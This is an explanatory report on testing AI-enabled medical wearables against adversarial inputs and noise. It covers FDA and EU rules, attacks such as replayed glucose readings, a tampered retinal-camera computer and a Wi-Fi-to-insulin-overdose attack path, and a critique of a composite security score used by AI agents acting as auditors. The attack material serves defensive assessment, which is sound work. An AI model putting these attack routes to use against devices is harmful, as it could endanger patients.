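*Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), recommends a security risk assessment alongside the ISO 14971 safety assessment because neither past incidents nor models can give the probability of an attack. Manufacturers should instead assess exploitability, or how easily someone could take advantage of a weakness.

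The FDA illustrates the difference between safety and security assessments with a software fault that users trigger only occasionally. The fault may be acceptable in a safety assessment, but an attacker could look for it and trigger it continuously. Similarly, a failure under FGSM is weak evidence of how likely an accident is, but an attacker who can alter the readings might cause that failure every time. A noise sweep is therefore mainly evidence for the safety assessment, while FGSM and PGD are mainly evidence for the security assessment.

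FDA also recommends assuming that an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, drop and replay data. FGSM and PGD cover only some of the alterations. An attacker could also record a patient's glucose readings on a normal night and replay them when glucose is low. The replayed readings are genuine, so even a model that withstands every perturbation within ε would give the wrong forecast. The receiving software can guard against this by checking where each reading came from and when the sensor took it.

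FDA also recommends considering attacks that could harm many patients at once. This makes transfer between people more important than it looks in an ordinary robustness test. If every device runs the same network, a single perturbation that works on most wearers is much more dangerous than perturbations that an attacker has to compute separately for each person.

Security measures can also create safety risks. For example, a filter that rejects suspicious glucose readings might reject a real, sudden drop in glucose. Tests of such a defence should therefore include unusual but genuine recordings as well as attacked ones.

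Exploitability tends to increase over a device's life, and FDA suggests repeating security tests at regular intervals, such as once a year. A PGD result can go out of date even if the model hasn't changed, because researchers may publish a better attack or someone may leak the weights.

### What the rules say about adversarial and noise tests

The table covers the main US and EU rules as they stood in the second half of 2026.

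| Rule | Status | Adversarial inputs | Random noise | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | Final, not binding | Not named in its testing advice | Not named in its testing advice | None for either test |
| Section 524B | US law | Not named | Not named | None |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Draft | Lists model evasion as a risk | Not among its listed security risks | None in effect |
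| EU Medical Device Regulation | EU law | Not named | Not named | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | EU law, but not yet applicable to high-risk systems | Named | Covers errors and faults in general | None |

FDA's cybersecurity guidance recommends testing how a device handles malformed and unexpected inputs, and lists robustness and fuzz testing under that heading. Fuzz testing feeds software large amounts of random or invalid data to see whether it crashes. Every value in an FGSM window can be valid, so a device could pass a fuzz test and still give a dangerous answer under FGSM.

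The guidance also recommends penetration testing, in which testers try to break into the system. The report should state the testers' expertise and independence, along with the scope, duration, methods and findings. It would be sensible to report the same details for an FGSM test.

Section 524B of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act is binding and applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. FDA includes devices that can connect unintentionally, so the section probably covers most wearables with a phone app. Manufacturers must submit a list of the device's software components and a plan for handling vulnerabilities found after it goes on sale. They must also maintain processes that provide "reasonable assurance" of security. An FGSM or PGD test could contribute to that assurance, but the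 law doesn't require one.

In July 2026, the official page for FDA's separate AI guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), still marked it as a draft that was "not for implementation", so a manufacturer can't cite it as an official pass mark. FDA has put the final version on the B-list, its lower-priority list of planned guidance. According to *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025), the draft's security risks include data poisoning and model evasion. Model evasion means altering an input so that the model gets it wrong, as FGSM does.

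The EU Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to manage risk, ensure reliable performance and information security, and develop software according to the state of the art. It leaves the choice of robustness test to the manufacturer and the body that assesses the device.

Article 15 of the AI Act comes closest to requiring an adversarial test. It requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, with security measures that address "adversarial examples" where appropriate. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which would include sensor noise. The article doesn't name FGSM or Gaussian noise, and it sets no numerical threshold for an "appropriate" level.

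An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, gives manufacturers more time to comply with the AI Act. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new deadlines as 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products and 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. The original Act put AI medical devices that need an outside assessment in the regulated-products group, so the August 2028 deadline probably applies to most medical wearables.

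A manufacturer can't truthfully say that a device "meets the FGSM requirement" of any of these rules. It has to choose its own limit and explain why that limit protects patients.

### Attacks that begin in other equipment

The insulin attack described earlier was part of a broader study in which Elnawawy and colleagues (2024) examined 20 FDA-authorised AI devices. For each device, they looked for published attacks on its type of model, then for weaknesses in equipment that could connect to it. They list known vulnerabilities in compatible equipment for nine of the 20.

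One device detects eye disease from photographs of the retina. Its manufacturer had considered the security of the software but not of the camera. The researchers found no known flaw in the camera itself, but it came with a Windows 7 computer that had known flaws. An attacker could use that computer to alter the photographs before the AI software received them. An FGSM test would show whether small alterations could change the diagnosis, but it wouldn't show that an attacker could use the computer to make them.

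Assessing each component separately can also underestimate a risk. An attacker who can alter glucose readings and read meal times and insulin doses from a patient's phone can use that information to make false readings believable. Assessed alone, the access to the phone would look like a minor privacy problem. Elnawawy and colleagues criticise failure modes and effects analysis, a standard method, because it examines how individual components fail but doesn't follow an attack through the whole system.

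The researchers' findings don't prove that all 20 devices are vulnerable. Some manufacturers kept their models secret, so the researchers guessed the model type from published work on similar tasks. They also say that a published attack on one type of model doesn't prove that a particular device is vulnerable. They knew of no real attack on a glucose management system when they wrote the paper.

In 2025, Mitra and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, concluded that attackers could feed false data into 11 of 15 AI devices through connected equipment. They also found that for more than 65% of FDA-authorised AI devices, the public summary either didn't describe the security assessment or described an inadequate one. Some manufacturers may have done better assessments without publishing them.

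They also used a language model to write out possible attack paths. For d-Nav, an app that calculates insulin doses, the model listed nine steps, starting with the patient's Wi-Fi network and ending with an overdose. The list leaves out the device's safety margins and assumes that altered readings will make the neural network forecast the wrong glucose level. A PGD test could check that assumption. Establishing whether the whole attack works would also require testing the router, the app's checks on incoming data and the pump's dose limit.

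Some security failures bypass the model, so making the forecasting network more robust would not prevent them. Mitra and colleagues describe how more than 64,000 insulin pumps were recalled because an unauthorised person nearby might have been able to connect wirelessly and change the insulin delivery.

Other failures involve no attacker. The maker of the Dario glucose monitor recalled 126,271 units because the monitor's Android app could record the same reading twice. If a forecaster expects 12 readings taken five minutes apart, a duplicate makes glucose look steady when it may be falling. A tester can easily reproduce this fault by copying one reading and shifting the rest, but neither FGSM nor a noise sweep reproduces it.

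Adverse-event reports are useful for identifying event sequences in a risk analysis, but they are a poor basis for estimating probabilities. Mitra and colleagues found more than 1,460 reports for AI devices from 2015 to 2024, of which about 92% described malfunctions and 7.8% injuries. To calculate a rate, we would need to know how much people used the devices and how many problems went unreported. A report also doesn't establish that the AI caused the problem. About three-quarters of the authorised devices were for radiology, so it isn't surprising that the most common complaint was poor image quality, and wearables probably fail in different ways.

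### What a single security score hides

AI agents can now run some of these tests. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, three agents received a trained clinical model, patient data and written instructions for four tests, then had to write the code and report a score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 runs correctly, while the older GPT-4o completed 11. Claude's 18 runs cost about $12. Lack of time or programming skill is therefore no longer a good reason for manufacturers to skip basic tests.

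The agents followed supplied pseudocode, so the study measured whether they could carry out an audit, not whether they could choose the right one. The audited models were also much simpler than those in most wearables. They used tables of measurements to diagnose breast tumours or predict deaths in intensive care, and none was a neural network.

The audit's Security Posture Score runs from 0 to 100:

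Score = 100 × (0.35F + 0.25M + 0.20C + 0.20B)

Each component runs from 0 to 1. F measures robustness to FGSM, and M measures how hard it is to tell from the model whether a particular patient's record was in its training data. C measures how well predicted probabilities match actual outcomes. B measures how many small steps towards a patient with the opposite outcome are needed to change the model's prediction. A score of 80 or more is rated "production", a score from 65 to below 80 is rated "conditional", and anything lower is rated "not recommended".

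| Model | F | M | C | B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, logistic regression | 0.004 | 0.991 | 0.622 | 0.974 | 56.84 |
| Intensive care, logistic regression | 0.767 | 0.965 | 0.000 | 0.232 | 55.60 |
| Tumours, trained on FGSM examples | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.544 | 0.999 | 90.41 |

The first two models have almost the same score, but FGSM completely defeats the tumour model, while the intensive-care model gives misleading probabilities. A hospital couldn't tell from the score alone that the tumour model needs protection from altered inputs and the intensive-care model needs recalibration.

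The weights also let good results on one test make up for failure on another. A model with F = 0 and full marks elsewhere scores 65, which is enough for "conditional", so good privacy can compensate for a wrong diagnosis. ISO 14971 would treat privacy failures and wrong diagnoses as separate risks, each with its own probability and severity.

The formula for F makes this worse. F is 1 minus the fall in AUC, so if FGSM lowers a model's AUC from 1.0 to 0.5, which is no better than guessing, F is still 0.5. The paper describes such a model as scoring near 0, which doesn't match its formula. With full marks on the other components, the model would total 82.5 and could still be rated "production".

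The score doesn't include accuracy on clean data, so a useless model could score almost exactly 100. One example is a model that gives every patient the average risk of death, whatever the input. Neither FGSM nor any number of steps can change its output, the output reveals nothing about the training data, and its probabilities are correct on average.

Even the perfect F in the table is hard to interpret. The audited model was a collection of decision trees, which have no useful gradients, so the attack used the gradients of a logistic regression trained as a substitute. The paper acknowledges that the model may have been robust to the attack or that the substitute may have pointed the attack in the wrong direction. Gradient masking causes the same uncertainty, and readers can't see it from the score alone.

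The perturbation size is another problem. For the tumour data, ε was 0.15 in the raw units of every feature. Some features, such as the average smoothness of the cell outlines, vary by less than that across the whole dataset, while the area of the cell nuclei is in the hundreds or thousands. The attack could therefore push smoothness to impossible values while barely changing area. The near-zero F for logistic regression may reflect this choice of ε more than any realistic threat.

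For a safety claim, the manufacturer should report each test separately and set a minimum score for each, so that a good result on one can't hide a failure on another. A composite score might still help a hospital decide which models to examine first.

### Claims the tests can and can't support

These examples use invented results and assume that the attacks passed the checks described earlier.

| Supported | Not supported |
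|---|---|
| Accuracy stayed above 90% under FGSM at 0.025 g on 40 unseen adults. | The device is safe from attack. |
| None of our FGSM or PGD attacks with a budget of 5 mg/dL silenced a low-glucose alarm. | No error of up to 5 mg/dL can silence the alarm. |
| White noise at ten times the accelerometer's rated level, added before the filter, raised missed seizures from 8% to 9%. | The detector tolerates everyday movement. |
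| Model A lost less accuracy than model B at every noise level tested. | Model A will work better on new patients. |
| On recordings from 12 stroke survivors, our attacks changed the motor torque by at most 3 Nm. | An attack can't make the wearer fall. |
| FGSM changes smaller than the sensor's rated offset reversed 60% of the model's answers. | The device will be wrong 60% of the time. |

The first claim on the left applies only to the attack tested, since a stronger one might lower accuracy further. It should also specify whether accuracy stayed above 90% for every person or only on average. Even if all 40 people passed, the result would only give 95% confidence that fewer than about 7% of similar adults would fail. Lowering that limit on the failure rate to below 1% would take about 300 people with no failures.

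The claim about the 5 mg/dL error would need a certificate that covers the alarm, and the claim about new patients would need a test on new patients. The last row shows that people can also read too much into a bad result.

### The minimum to disclose

A reader should be able to repeat the test and see which claims it supports. At a minimum, a report should include:

1. The exact claim, the harm it concerns and the pass mark, including who chose the pass mark and whether they did so before seeing the results.
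2. The number of people tested, their ages and relevant conditions, and how the tester kept their data out of training, calibration and preprocessing.
3. The device, sensor position, firmware and model version, and the number of training runs tested.
4. The point in the signal path where the perturbation entered, and every filter or scaling step before and after it.
5. The perturbation size for each channel in physical units, with the formula for converting ε, σ or SNR.
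6. The attack settings, including the loss, the label, the number of steps and random starts, and what the attacker could see and change.
7. The results of the checks on the attack, including a comparison with random noise of the same size, and any check that failed.
8. Performance on clean data and at every strength tested, with the spread between people, the result for the worst-affected person and a margin of error based on the number of people.
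9. The effect on the final alarm, dose or motor command, as well as on the model's output.
10. Who ran the tests and how independent they were of the developers.
11. The people, disturbances and attack routes that the tests did not cover.
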